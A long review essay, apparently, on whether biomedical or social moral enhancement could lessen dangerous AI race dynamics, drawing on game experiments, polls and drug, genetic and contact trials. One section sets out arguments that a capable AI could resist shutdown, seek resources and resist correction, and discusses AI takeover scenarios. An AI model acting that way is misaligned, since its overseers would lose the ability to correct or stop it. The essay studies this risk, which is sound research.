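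The evidence that falling behind leads to recklessness is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen safety, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to being unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just been unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed. The researchers also found these results by exploring the data, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on them.

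The experiment suggests that people will race against a stranger they have no reason to dislike. It is much weaker evidence about bias between groups, because the researchers did not vary the rival's nationality or any other group identity. It also left out the central danger from AI, a disaster that hurts everybody. Unsafe players risked only their own earnings, so the experiment could not show whether people are more careful when everyone is at risk.

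### What the public thinks about the AI race

Surveys come closer to measuring group rivalry, since they ask people about a particular foreign country. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 37 percent of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI 10 out of 10, and 38 percent gave the same score for how concerned they would be if China led. People who knew more about AI cared more about US leadership, but were no more or less worried about China leading. RAND infers that this worry comes from broader views of China, not from fears about AI specifically.

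A later survey with differently worded questions suggests less enthusiasm. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults, in which 43 percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in developing AI, 34 percent said it was somewhat important, and 22 percent said it was not too or not at all important. Among people aged 65 and over, 56 percent chose one of the top two answers, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. The figures were 54 percent for Republicans and 34 percent for Democrats. The desire for national leadership in AI is therefore not a trait that all Americans share to the same degree.

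American voters seem to want their country to lead in AI, but to put safety first when the two conflict. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports a poll of 2,702 registered voters by the firm Change Research. When forced to choose, a majority preferred stricter rules on AI even if they might give China the lead. In an earlier poll by the same firm, most voters had also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China down. A preference for safety is easier to state in a poll than to keep after a rival has pulled ahead, but the result is evidence against the idea that public rivalry forces American leaders to race.

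*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019 by the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports an experiment in which Americans read one of three messages. The first was a nationalist message about staying ahead of China, the second warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and the third combined a similar warning with an appeal to use AI for the good of all people. The first and third messages changed little, but the warning about war alone led to a 27 percent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. Americans at the time may have been more worried about danger than attached to winning, though the drop came from one short message, years before most people had used a chatbot.

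None of these surveys measures enmity as the race model defines it. To do that, pollsters would have to ask people to compare three outcomes: their own country builds advanced AI safely, a rival does so, or somebody causes a disaster. Leaders' answers would matter more than the public's, but leaders rarely take part in such surveys.

### Bias or justified distrust?

A high value of e need not come from prejudice. A government might expect a hostile rival to use advanced AI to dominate other countries, which could be terrible for billions of people even if the rival kept its AI under control. Someone who cared about everyone equally would also want to prevent that. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats national rivalry this way, with a "rivalry coefficient" that reflects the fear of domination by a more capable opponent. That danger seems immediate, while the danger of losing control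 of AI lies in the future. Making officials more impartial would not remove this kind of enmity, and might strengthen it if they became more concerned about the rival's victims.

The first nuclear weapons illustrate the difficulty. Albert Einstein urged the United States to act because he feared a German bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote his later statement that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. His fear of a Nazi victory was justified, but he overestimated how close Germany was to a bomb, so better information would have changed his mind when kinder feelings would not have.

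Americans may be making a similar mistake about China. In the Pew survey, 36 percent thought China was ahead of the United States in AI, and 12 percent thought the United States was ahead. In the 2019 study, Americans also tended to rate China's AI research slightly above their own country's, although one analysis from the time put China's capability at about half of America's. Overestimating a rival makes a race more dangerous, but it is a factual error, and people biased in favour of their own side would be expected to make the opposite one.

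Distrust can itself come from bias. People may believe the worst about a foreign government on evidence that would not convince them about their own. The experiments that Balliet and colleagues reviewed suggest that bias and distrust both contribute to favouritism, which was smaller but still present when the other person's choice could not affect the result. This comparison is rough because it uses different sets of experiments.

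National pride is another possible motive. *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition* argues that countries may race for prestige as well as security, with the space race as its main example. A government that wanted the prestige of building advanced AI first would still have a reason to race even if it had proof that its rival was trustworthy.

An experiment could separate these motives fairly well. Pairs of participants would race for money, and both would lose it if the winner had cut corners on safety and failed. Some would face a compatriot and others a foreigner. In half the races, participants would know only their rival's nationality. In the other half, the experimenters would also tell them in advance exactly how safe the rival's choice was and guarantee what they would get if the rival won. If participants took more risks against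 foreigners only when they were uncertain, the cause would be distrust. If they did so even with the guarantee, the cause would be bias or national pride. Paying participants to predict the rival's choice accurately would show whether their distrust was justified.

Such a study would need about 2,600 participants, each making one choice, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the guarantee's effect on the gap. This assumes that the gap is the size Romano and colleagues found between compatriots and others (d = 0.22) and that the guarantee removes it completely. Researchers could easily recruit that many people online, but repeating the study with officials and AI engineers would be much harder.

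Governments could reduce unjustified distrust with better information, and justified distrust with verification or a real change in the rival's behaviour. Only distrust that comes from bias calls for changing people's psychology. That bias might still be worth reducing, since a biased official may ignore good evidence that a rival is keeping its promises.

### Kind developers could still lose control

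A powerful AI system would not be easy to control even if its developers were entirely unselfish and well-meaning. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual reasons for concern. Developers find it hard to specify exactly what they want, as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. An AI with almost any goal would also have a reason to avoid being shut down and to acquire resources, because both would help it achieve that goal. If developers noticed a mistake and tried to correct it, a sufficiently capable system might resist.

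The race model leaves out this problem because a team that takes every precaution is certain to succeed. Suppose the best precautions work only with probability k, so that the chance of success is ks instead of s. The teams' choices stay the same, since k reduces the gains and losses from skipping precautions in the same proportion. With two teams and µ = 0.5, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.25 lowers the risk by 0.75 × k. If k is 0.6, the risk falls from 0.85 to 0.4, but if k is 0.1, it falls only from 0.975 to 0.9. Better motives therefore help most when engineers already know how to build safe systems and competition stops them from doing it. People who think nobody knows how, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, should expect little benefit from kinder developers who still build the system.

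The model probably understates the value of goodwill, though, because its teams cannot choose to stop. Two teams that didn't mind which of them succeeded could wait until k was higher without giving anything up.

Swoboda and colleagues also examine a popular argument that seems to make human failings the whole problem. They call it the Argument from Human Frailty and reconstruct it in this way:

1. Human frailty is a necessary condition of AI posing an existential risk.
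2. If so, people can reduce that risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes over.

The conclusion is that there is little need to spend significant resources on such scenarios. "Frailty" here covers selfishness and recklessness, but also ignorance, poor reasoning and organisational failings.

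The first premise is weak. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who work separately and behave reasonably, but whose results turn out to be dangerous when combined. If every mistake counts as a frailty, including the failure to foresee this danger, the premise is true of any harm from any technology and doesn't help identify what to fix. The fifth premise is also doubtful, since people may need to study takeover scenarios to find out which frailties matter. And humanity may not be able to reduce its frailties enough in time if it gets only one chance with superintelligent AI.

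The same ambiguity can lead people who want to improve human motives to infer that selfishness and tribalism lie behind the danger from AI from the broader claim that human failings do. Human failings may lie behind the danger simply because humans build the systems. Whether selfishness and tribalism do depends on how many of the likely mistakes a kinder person would have avoided.

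## Can drugs, brain stimulation or genetic selection change moral motives?

Kinder people would avoid some of the mistakes that could make AI dangerous, so it matters whether biomedical techniques can make people kinder. Persson and Savulescu admitted in 2011 that no usable technique would be available soon. Since then, researchers have tested hormones, antidepressants, psychedelics and electric currents on thousands of volunteers, and companies have begun selling genetic predictions to couples choosing between embryos.

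### Oxytocin

Oxytocin is a hormone involved in childbirth and breastfeeding. Leng, Leng and Ludwig (2022), in *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, trace its reputation as a social drug to animal experiments. High doses injected into the brain led rats that had never given birth to look after pups, but only if researchers had first given them oestrogen. In human studies, researchers use a nasal spray instead. They usually assume that it makes strangers seem less threatening by acting on the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. But the spray also raises oxytocin in the blood far above normal levels, so some of its effects may begin outside the brain.

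Oxytocin became famous because of a trust game in which an investor sends a stranger some money, the experimenters triple it, and the stranger returns as much as he likes. Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported in 2005 that men who sniffed oxytocin sent about 17 percent more than men who sniffed a placebo. By 2015, six studies had failed to find the same effect. Ernst Fehr, the senior author of the original paper, then helped repeat the experiment with 677 men, as the team recounts in *Oxytocin and Trust*. They concluded that they could no longer endorse the general claim that oxytocin increases trust. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) reports two failed attempts to reproduce another large effect, from a test of whether people would leave an envelope of private information open.

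The evidence is better for a narrower claim, that oxytocin increases trust in men who trust others little. *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust* (Vogt, Bengart and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 359 such men, identified by questionnaire. In an anonymous game, those given oxytocin sent about 15 percent more. Adding 219 similar men from an earlier sample raised the figure to 16.9 percent. In the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, Fehr suggests that the hormone may make such men expect more cooperation or fear being cheated less, but the study did not test either explanation.

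*Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*, by Kroll and colleagues, reports conflicting evidence. They tested 211 people, added data from 321 in Fehr's large replication, and found that any effect was too small to interest most laboratories. People with little trust did not respond differently from the rest. The two results may be compatible, because the first hint of an effect on distrustful men came from sessions in which the players had no contact with each other. If the effect depends on this lack of contact, it would be of little use to negotiators who meet face to face.

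Trusting someone is also different from caring about him, since an investor may send more money only because he expects more back. *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (2011), by Carsten De Dreu and colleagues, looked more directly at whom people care about. In the experiments, described in National Geographic's *No love for outsiders*, 280 Dutch men took oxytocin or a placebo. In one experiment, they decided whether to sacrifice one man to save several others. Men on the placebo were equally willing whether he had a Dutch, German or Arab name. Compared with them, men on oxytocin were much less willing to sacrifice a man with a Dutch name, but no more willing to sacrifice one with a German or Arab name.

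*Oxytocin has ‘tend-and-defend’ functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates* (Triki, Daughters and De Dreu, 2022) reports a similar pattern with money. Participants in groups of three could pay into a pool that helped their own group or one that also hurt a rival group. Oxytocin increased contributions only to the first pool. In the notation used earlier, it raised α, the weight on fellow members, and left γ, the weight on outsiders, unchanged. That would make people both less selfish and more biased toward their own group. *The Role of Oxytocin in Antisocial Personality Disorders* reviews a trial of 60 men in which those given oxytocin also lied more to benefit their group.

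In other experiments, oxytocin made people less hostile to outsiders. Markus Heinrichs and co-authors studied men from real rival groups, who gave up money to reduce their rivals' gains after taking a placebo but not after taking oxytocin. In *The effects of intranasal oxytocin on black participants' responses to outgroup acceptance*, the hormone increased liking and cooperation towards outsiders who had just given positive feedback. In *Oxytocin promotes coordinated out-group attack during intergroup conflict in humans*, a study of 480 men, it reduced contributions to attacks but made the attackers better coordinated. *Intranasal oxytocin interacts with testosterone reactivity to modulate parochial altruism* (Cherki, Winter and colleagues, 2024) calls the findings on outsiders inconsistent. Its own experiment, with 204 students, found different effects in men and women.

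One explanation is that oxytocin makes people more sensitive to whatever social signals they receive. If so, it might improve relations between two governments that were already becoming friendlier and worsen them between two that felt threatened. The effect may also depend on personal history. *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men’s generosity depending on their childhood experiences* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which a dose increased donations among people who had experienced more childhood adversity.

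### Serotonin drugs

Antidepressants such as citalopram act on serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes one hypothesis, that serotonin helps people hold back from actions they expect to have unpleasant results. Most people find it unpleasant to hurt someone, so more serotonin should make them less willing to do it.

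The psychologist Molly Crockett has run the best-known tests. In an experiment she and colleagues published in 2010, volunteers who had taken one dose of citalopram were less willing to approve of killing one person to save several. They also punished fewer unfair players in the ultimatum game by rejecting their offers. This was not obviously a moral improvement. Someone who never punishes unfairness spares other people's feelings but lets cheats prosper, and an AI treaty would need people willing to penalise violations.

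In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015), participants chose between amounts of money and numbers of real electric shocks, some for themselves and some for an anonymous stranger. According to University College London's announcement of the results, people on a placebo gave up an average of 35 pence per shock to spare themselves and 44 pence to spare the stranger. People on citalopram gave up an average of 60 and 73 pence.

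Citalopram made people less willing to hurt others for profit because it made them give more weight to pain, both their own and the stranger's, relative to money. It did not make them care more about the stranger relative to themselves. People on the placebo valued the stranger's pain about 26 percent more than their own, and people on citalopram about 22 percent more. The study also tested levodopa, a Parkinson's drug that increases dopamine. Levodopa removed the extra concern for the stranger.

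*Effect of acute citalopram on self-referential emotional processing and social cognition*, a 2020 trial, found that people cooperated more often in a prisoner's dilemma after a single dose of citalopram. The researchers had predicted this, but call their support for the theory tentative. Single doses are also a poor guide to the effects of regular use, because they can paradoxically lower serotonin in some parts of the brain.

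Longer treatment has given mixed results. *Antidepressant treatment, not depression, leads to reductions in behavioral and neural responses to pain empathy* (Rütgen, Pletti et al., 2019) found that depressed patients felt less distress at other people's pain after three months on antidepressants. The Australian ReINVEST trial gave the antidepressant sertraline or a placebo to 630 impulsive men with records of violence. Violent offending did not clearly fall overall, though the men on sertraline committed fewer further domestic violence offences. The trial is unusually useful because it measured crimes rather than behaviour in games, but impulsively violent men are a small part of the problem with AI.

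### MDMA and psychedelics

MDMA, or ecstasy, makes brain cells release serotonin and other chemicals. It also briefly raises oxytocin, which may contribute to its social effects, according to *The effect of MDMA administration on oxytocin concentration level* (2025). Gabay, Kempton and colleagues (2019) gave 20 men MDMA or a placebo before a repeated prisoner's dilemma. MDMA made them cooperate more with trustworthy partners but not with untrustworthy ones. *MDMA enhances emotional empathy and prosocial behavior* (Hysek, Schmid and colleagues, 2014) reports that a dose increased emotional empathy among 32 volunteers and made the men more generous in dividing money. Both experiments measured people during the hours when the drug was active.

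Classic psychedelics such as psilocybin and LSD stimulate one type of serotonin receptor and temporarily change how parts of the brain communicate. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* explains that this may help some users break harmful habits of thought. The philosopher Brian Earp hopes that guided use of psychedelics could improve someone's moral responses generally, which would avoid Agar's worry about strengthening one capacity alone.

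The trials test for more modest changes, such as increased empathy. In *Psilocybin increases emotional empathy in patients with major depression*, Jungwirth, von Rotz and colleagues (2025) gave 51 patients one dose of psilocybin or a placebo. Those on psilocybin felt more empathy, mostly with people in happy situations, and the difference lasted at least two weeks. In 2017, Pokorny and colleagues found a similar short-term rise in healthy volunteers, but no change in the volunteers' answers to moral dilemmas.

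In a longer trial, Roland Griffiths and colleagues (2018) gave 75 people either a very low dose or high doses of psilocybin, along with a programme of meditation and other spiritual practices. Six months later, the high-dose groups reported more closeness to others, gratitude and forgiveness than the low-dose group, and people who knew them also noticed more improvement. But the volunteers wanted spiritual change, and those people may have heard about the experience.

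Hardly anyone mistakes a strong dose of these drugs for a placebo. In a large trial of MDMA for post-traumatic stress, published in 2023, 94 percent of those who took the drug and 75 percent of those who took the placebo guessed correctly which they had received. People who expect to become more loving may say they have, and those who know they missed the drug may be disappointed. Researchers could reduce this problem by recording what participants do, such as whether they turn up for unpaid work months later, without telling them it is part of the study.

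Feeling connected to everything does not reliably lead people to accept outsiders either. In *Right-Wing Psychedelia* (2021), Brian Pace and Neşe Devenot collected cases of psychedelic users who kept or adopted authoritarian and racist politics. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* mentions calls to study whether the drugs make people more suggestible and easier for charismatic leaders to abuse. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that attacked the Tokyo subway, gave its members LSD in initiation rituals.

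### Brain stimulation

Researchers can pass a weak current through the scalp to make the brain cells beneath it more or less likely to fire, or to synchronize activity in two regions. In a 2026 experiment, Jie Hu, Marius Moisa and Christian Ruff applied a rhythmic current to the frontal and parietal regions of 44 people while they divided money with others. The participants became slightly more generous during the stimulation.

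The most striking result comes from *Increasing honesty in humans with noninvasive brain stimulation* (Maréchal, Cohn and colleagues, 2017), in which 145 people rolled dice in private and were paid for reporting certain numbers. Many cheated, but far fewer did so when a current stimulated the right side of the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in self-control. In a second experiment, with 156 people, the current reduced cheating when the cheater would keep the money but not when it went to someone else. If that holds more widely, stimulation might restrain an executive who lies to get rich but not an official who lies for his country.

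Even changes in self-control can depend on the situation. Ruff, Ugazio and Fehr reported in 2013 that stimulating a nearby region made people share more when a partner could punish them for selfishness, but share less when nobody could. Results can also depend on what researchers measure. In *Stimulation of the Prefrontal Cortex Reduces Intentions to Commit Aggression* (Choy, Raine and Hamilton, 2018), participants said a day after stimulation that they would be less likely to commit the assaults described in two stories, but they stuck as many pins as the control group into a doll that represented a friend or partner.

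These studies are small and few laboratories have repeated them. Kudlek mentions research in which stimulation reduced impulsiveness in psychopaths and helped treat addiction. For now, these uses are more realistic than making healthy people more impartial.

### What heritability shows

Genetic proposals start from the finding that moral traits run in families partly because of genes. Researchers usually estimate the genetic contribution by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the DNA that varies between people. A simple formula estimates heritability, the share of variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences, by doubling the difference between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations. If identical twins' generosity correlated at 0.3 and fraternal twins' at 0.2, heritability would be 2 × (0.3 − 0.2),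 or 20 percent.

In a study of Swedish twins, Cesarini, Dawes and colleagues (2009) found a similar result for giving money away. Rhee and Waldman (2002) pooled 51 twin and adoption studies of antisocial behaviour, including aggression, and estimated its heritability at about 41 percent.

Heritability describes differences between people in a particular place and time. It does not mean that 41 percent of a man's aggression comes from his genes, or that his aggression is hard to change. Historians estimate that murder rates in western Europe have fallen more than tenfold since the Middle Ages, much too fast for genetic change to explain. Twin studies also don't identify the genes involved. A few rare mutations have large effects. In 1993, Han Brunner and colleagues linked one to impulsive violence among men in a Dutch family. But ordinary differences in temperament depend on thousands of common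 variants, each with a tiny effect.

### Choosing between embryos

A polygenic score adds up those tiny effects to predict a trait. Couples having fertility treatment can ask a laboratory to test a few cells from each embryo, calculate its score and tell them which embryo has the highest. The expected gain over a random choice, in standard deviations of the trait, is roughly

gain = E × √(R²/2)

R² is the share of the differences between people that the score explains. The formula halves it because full siblings vary only half as much as unrelated people. E is how many standard deviations above average the best embryo in a batch tends to be. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten, so doubling the batch from five to ten improves the result by only a third.

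Agreeableness is probably the personality trait closest to concern for others. Questionnaires measure it by asking about things like sympathy and trust. Ted Schwaba and colleagues (2025) combined genetic data on 611,000 to 1.14 million people for each of the main personality traits. They estimated that common genetic variants explain 4.8 to 9.3 percent of the differences in each trait, so even a perfect score based on those variants could explain no more than that. In 2019, Allegrini, Selzam and colleagues built a genetic score that explained up to 11 percent of the differences in intelligence. The table applies the formula to these figures and to a weaker score that explains 1 percent.

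| Differences explained | Best of 2 embryos | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 4.8 percent (lower limit for personality) | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 9.3 percent (upper limit for personality) | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 11 percent (intelligence) | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

Choosing the best of ten embryos by the intelligence score would add 0.36 standard deviations, or about 5.4 IQ points. The true gain is probably lower, because such scores partly reflect the homes that parents provide, which siblings share. Personality scores have less of this problem, according to Schwaba and colleagues, but an actual score would fall short of the limits in the table because researchers can estimate each variant's effect only roughly. If a score explained 1 percent of the variation in agreeableness, the best of ten embryos would gain 0.11 standard deviations. A random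 person from a population with that gain would be more agreeable than a random person from one without it only about 53 percent of the time, and agreeable people are not necessarily fair to foreigners.

Both calculations assume that all ten embryos are healthy and that the chosen one leads to a birth. Many couples have fewer to choose from. Parents who also wanted to avoid disease would have to give up some of the gain in other traits.

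Companies that test embryos have concentrated on disease, height and intelligence, which are more in demand than kindness. The Guardian reported in 2024 that Heliospect Genomics was charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos and promising a gain of more than six IQ points. In 2025 Nucleus Genomics began selling a cheaper service that included intelligence, and another company, Herasight, offered IQ predictions for up to $50,000. The geneticist Shai Carmi told The Wall Street Journal that year that choosing the best of ten embryos would add three or four IQ points on average and would not produce a prodigy.

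Carmi had also helped test selection on 28 large families whose children were already adults. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven of them. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics said in 2024 that polygenic embryo selection was not appropriate for clinical use, and the American Society for Reproductive Medicine took a similar view in late 2025. Yudkowsky and other advocates of smarter researchers have in mind much larger gains than a few IQ points.

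### Editing embryos

Editing could in principle do more than selection, because it isn't limited to the variants the parents carry. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the first edited babies, twins whose embryos he had altered to try to protect them from HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Zuccaro and colleagues reported in 2020 that cutting DNA in human embryos could make cells lose a large part of a chromosome, or all of it. Newer methods that change single letters of DNA avoid many of these cuts but can still make unintended changes.

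In 2025 several American start-ups, including Preventive, which had raised $30 million, announced plans to research embryo editing. That year, three scientific and industry organisations called for a ten-year moratorium on using it to create children. American law already prevents regulators from considering such trials.

Altering a moral trait would be much harder than correcting one faulty gene. Scientists would have to find out which of thousands of variants cause differences in the trait, then change many of them at once. Most of these variants probably affect other traits too. Scientists couldn't observe the result in an embryo, and it would take years to learn whether the child had become unusually kind or merely compliant.

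### Three tests for a moral enhancer

A treatment could reduce the danger from AI in the way Persson and Savulescu hope only if it changed people's conduct, not just their answers in a laboratory. The change would also have to last and extend to how people treat outsiders.

The best evidence of changed conduct comes from stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though philosophers in this debate discuss them less often than oxytocin. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* suggests that methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, might count as a moral enhancer for people whose impulses lead them to harm others. Le Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Swedish records to compare people with ADHD who started medication with similar people who did not. Over two years, the medicated group had a 13 percent lower rate of first criminal offences. Stimulants therefore probably improve conduct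 in some patients, and sertraline might do so in some violent men. But both seem to work by restraining impulses, and a decision to rush an AI system may take months of careful planning.

No candidate has reliably extended moral concern to outsiders. Oxytocin has come closest, in the experiment with real rival groups, but it has also increased favouritism. Citalopram made people spare anonymous strangers from pain, but those strangers were not from a rival group.

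Psilocybin's effects may last, if the reports from Griffiths's volunteers and their friends are accurate. Researchers have mostly measured the effects of oxytocin, MDMA and brain stimulation within hours, and people would have to keep taking stimulants or antidepressants to maintain the effects. Genetic changes would last a lifetime and could pass to later generations, but no one has yet shown that choosing or editing an embryo makes the person treat others better.

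## Can training, contact and persuasion reduce selfishness and group bias?

Training, contact and persuasion are cheaper to test than drugs or gene editing, and researchers have tried them on far more people. Some trials have followed thousands of participants for months and recorded their actions as well as their words. Most aimed to reduce either self-focus or bias against one particular group, and success with one is weak evidence about the other.

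### Making people less selfish

In Tania Singer's ReSource project in Germany, about 300 adults trained for up to nine months. Separate three-month courses covered attention, compassion and understanding what other people think. In the compassion course, participants practised wishing others well and took turns telling a partner about difficult experiences. Anne Böckler and colleagues reported in 2018 that this course increased altruism the most, as measured by donations and games for real money. The attention course, which most resembles popular mindfulness apps, had little effect on altruism. The participants were volunteers willing to train for months, so other people may respond differently. The researchers measured altruism during the programme, so the results don't show how long the increase lasted.

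Other research on meditation is less encouraging. Ute Kreplin and colleagues reviewed 22 trials in 2018 and found that meditation made people somewhat more compassionate and empathetic, but no less aggressive or prejudiced. Compassion increased only in studies where the meditation teacher had co-written the study or the comparison group was waiting for a place on the course. A teacher who hopes for a particular result may pass that hope on to the class, and people on a waiting list get none of the attention the meditators do.

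Children may be easier to change. In a German programme called Balu und Du, volunteers, most of them students, spend an afternoon a week with a primary-school child for about a year. Fabian Kosse and colleagues (2020) studied about 600 children from disadvantaged families and offered mentors to a randomly chosen group of them. They combined the children's gifts in a sharing game, measures of trust and mothers' reports of how the children treated others into one score. Two years after the mentoring ended, children who had been offered a mentor scored roughly a quarter of a standard deviation higher than those who had not. This is the best evidence that a programme can reduce self-focus for years, although the mothers knew whether their children had mentors, which could have biased their reports.

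Peter Singer helped run a direct test of his view that reasoning widens moral concern. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside. Some read and discussed an argument against eating factory-farmed meat, and the others discussed charitable giving. The researchers then obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Meat fell from 52 to 45 percent of purchases among those who had discussed eating meat, and stayed at 52 percent among the others. The difference showed no sign of fading over the few weeks of data. In a second study, the same researchers found that meat fell from 30 to 23 percent of purchases after a similar class.

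The class changed how students treated beings far outside their own group, but students only had to choose a different lunch. An earlier survey of professors by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethicists were more likely than other professors to condemn eating meat, but about as likely to have eaten it at their last evening meal. Moral arguments can therefore change behavior, but people may not live by them even after studying them for a whole career.

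### Reducing bias against another group

The implicit association test measures how quickly people pair Black and white faces with pleasant and unpleasant words. Calvin Lai and colleagues (2016) tested nine ways of reducing the bias it measures, in experiments with 6,321 participants at 18 universities. In one, participants read a vivid story in which a white man attacks them and a Black man rescues them. All nine worked immediately, but none still had an effect a few hours or days later. Patrick Forscher and colleagues (2019) pooled 492 studies and found that changing people's scores on such tests did not reliably change their behaviour.

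Spending time with members of the other group seems more promising. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that contact reduces prejudice if people meet as equals, share a goal and have the support of those in authority. Salma Mousa (2020) tested this in northern Iraq, where Islamic State had driven many Christians from their homes. She organised football leagues for 51 amateur Christian teams, giving some extra Muslim players and others extra Christian players.

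Christians with Muslim football teammates were 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize, and six months later they were more likely to train with Muslims. But off the field, Mousa found little change in whether they visited a restaurant in mainly Muslim Mosul or attended a mixed social event.

The effect of contact also depends on whether people meet as partners or opponents. In a study of 1,261 men in India, Matt Lowe (2021) organised cricket leagues for men of different castes. Having teammates from other castes increased friendships across castes and reduced favouritism. Playing against men from other castes generally made players less likely to mix and trade across castes.

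In the Nigerian city of Kaduna, which has a history of religious riots, Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren (2018) studied 849 young Christian and Muslim men. Some took a 16-week computer course in mixed classes and others in classes with only their own religion. Men in the mixed classes expressed no less prejudice when questioned, but they discriminated less in games with money than men in the single-religion classes. The single-religion classes seem to have made discrimination worse, which explains part of the difference.

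The broadest success comes from Turkish primary schools that had taken in many Syrian refugees. Sule Alan and colleagues (2021) tested a programme in 80 schools with 6,522 pupils, in which teachers spent part of each week helping children see situations from other people's point of view. By the end of the school year, there was less violence, and more friendships had formed between Turkish and Syrian children. Pupils were also more trusting and generous, even towards children they didn't know at other schools. Few other trials have found that people treat strangers better outside the place where they were trained.

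### Conversations, games and feeds

In deep canvassing, a canvasser tries to persuade a voter at the front door by listening without judging and asking about a time when others treated the voter badly for being different. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla helped expose a 2014 study that claimed lasting success but used invented data. They then ran their own trial with 501 voters in Miami. A conversation of about ten minutes made voters warmer towards transgender people, and the effect lasted at least three months.

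In later experiments with 6,869 voters, Kalla and Broockman found that similar conversations reduced hostility to unauthorised immigrants by only about 0.08 standard deviations, though the effect lasted at least four months. The smaller figure is the better guide here because immigration is more like the problem of rival nations than transgender rights are.

Much of the recent research on adults concerns American political parties. Jan Voelkel and colleagues (2024) tested 25 short treatments on 32,059 people and found that 23 reduced hostility to the other party, the best by about 10 points on a 101-point scale. Some of the reduction in hostility remained after two weeks. One of the most effective treatments was a beer advertisement in which strangers build a bar together before learning that they disagree about politics. Only six reduced support for undemocratic practices, so people can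 feel warmer towards opponents and still be willing to deny them power unfairly.

Derek Holliday and colleagues (2025) pooled 77 such treatments from 25 studies. The average improvement was 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and it faded within two weeks. In experiments, they also tested giving people several treatments at once or repeating them later, but neither made the effect much larger or longer-lasting.

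The quiz game Tango seems to have longer-lasting effects. Woodley, DeFilippis and colleagues (2025), in *Defusing political animosity in the United States with a cooperative online quiz*, report five experiments with 4,493 players. The game pairs a Democrat with a Republican, who chat online and answer questions as a team. According to Harvard Gazette's *Social media fueled divisions. Teaming up may help heal* (2025), the designers made partners need each other by including some questions that favour Republicans, such as ones about the family from *Duck Dynasty*, and others that favour Democrats, such as ones about the characters in *Stranger Things*. Other questions have answers that one side may find uncomfortable, such as the fact that immigrants commit relatively few crimes or that few gun deaths involve assault-style weapons.

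After an hour of play, people felt warmer towards the other party and believed its members thought better of them. They also divided money more fairly. In one experiment, players who had teamed up with an opponent gave much more of a $100 pot to members of the opposing party. Woodley and colleagues found that such changes lasted up to four months, though improvements in attitudes to democracy lasted only a week. They compare the overall effect to reversing about 15 years of rising polarisation. That is impressive for an hour's quiz, but the participants had all agreed to take part in an online study.

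Tango (2024) notes that dialogue programmes often miss the most entrenched people, because those who join are already open to civil discussion. A game like the one it describes may attract a wider range of people, but it can still work better for some than for others. Another game, *GuesSync!*, reduced negative feelings towards the other party among Democrats but not among Republicans.

Changing social media feeds requires even less effort from people. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days. They moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down for some participants and up for others. Northeastern Global News reports that people who saw fewer of these posts became about 2 points warmer towards the other party on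 a 100-point scale, while those who saw more became 2 points cooler. One of the researchers said users could not notice the change.

Two points is a very small effect, but a platform could produce it for millions of people at low cost. However, when Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced content from like-minded sources in the feeds of 23,377 Facebook users for three months, they found no measurable effect on polarisation. The two results are compatible if angry posts polarise people more than one-sided posts do.

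### Why small studies exaggerate

Journals are more likely to publish a striking result than a null one. This makes published small studies misleading, because chance affects their results more and only a large effect will be statistically significant.

Imagining contact with another group can have a much smaller effect than an early experiment suggests. In 2010, Senel Husnu and Richard Crisp asked 33 British students to imagine either a pleasant meeting with a Muslim stranger or an outdoor scene. Those who imagined the meeting were more interested in getting to know Muslims, by 0.86 standard deviations. When the Many Labs project repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people, the difference was about 0.13 standard deviations.

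With 33 people split between two groups, the measured effect (d) must be at least about 0.71 to be significant at the usual level. If the true effect is 0.13, any significant benefit found in a study of that size will be more than five times the true one. With 6,000 people, the threshold is about 0.05.

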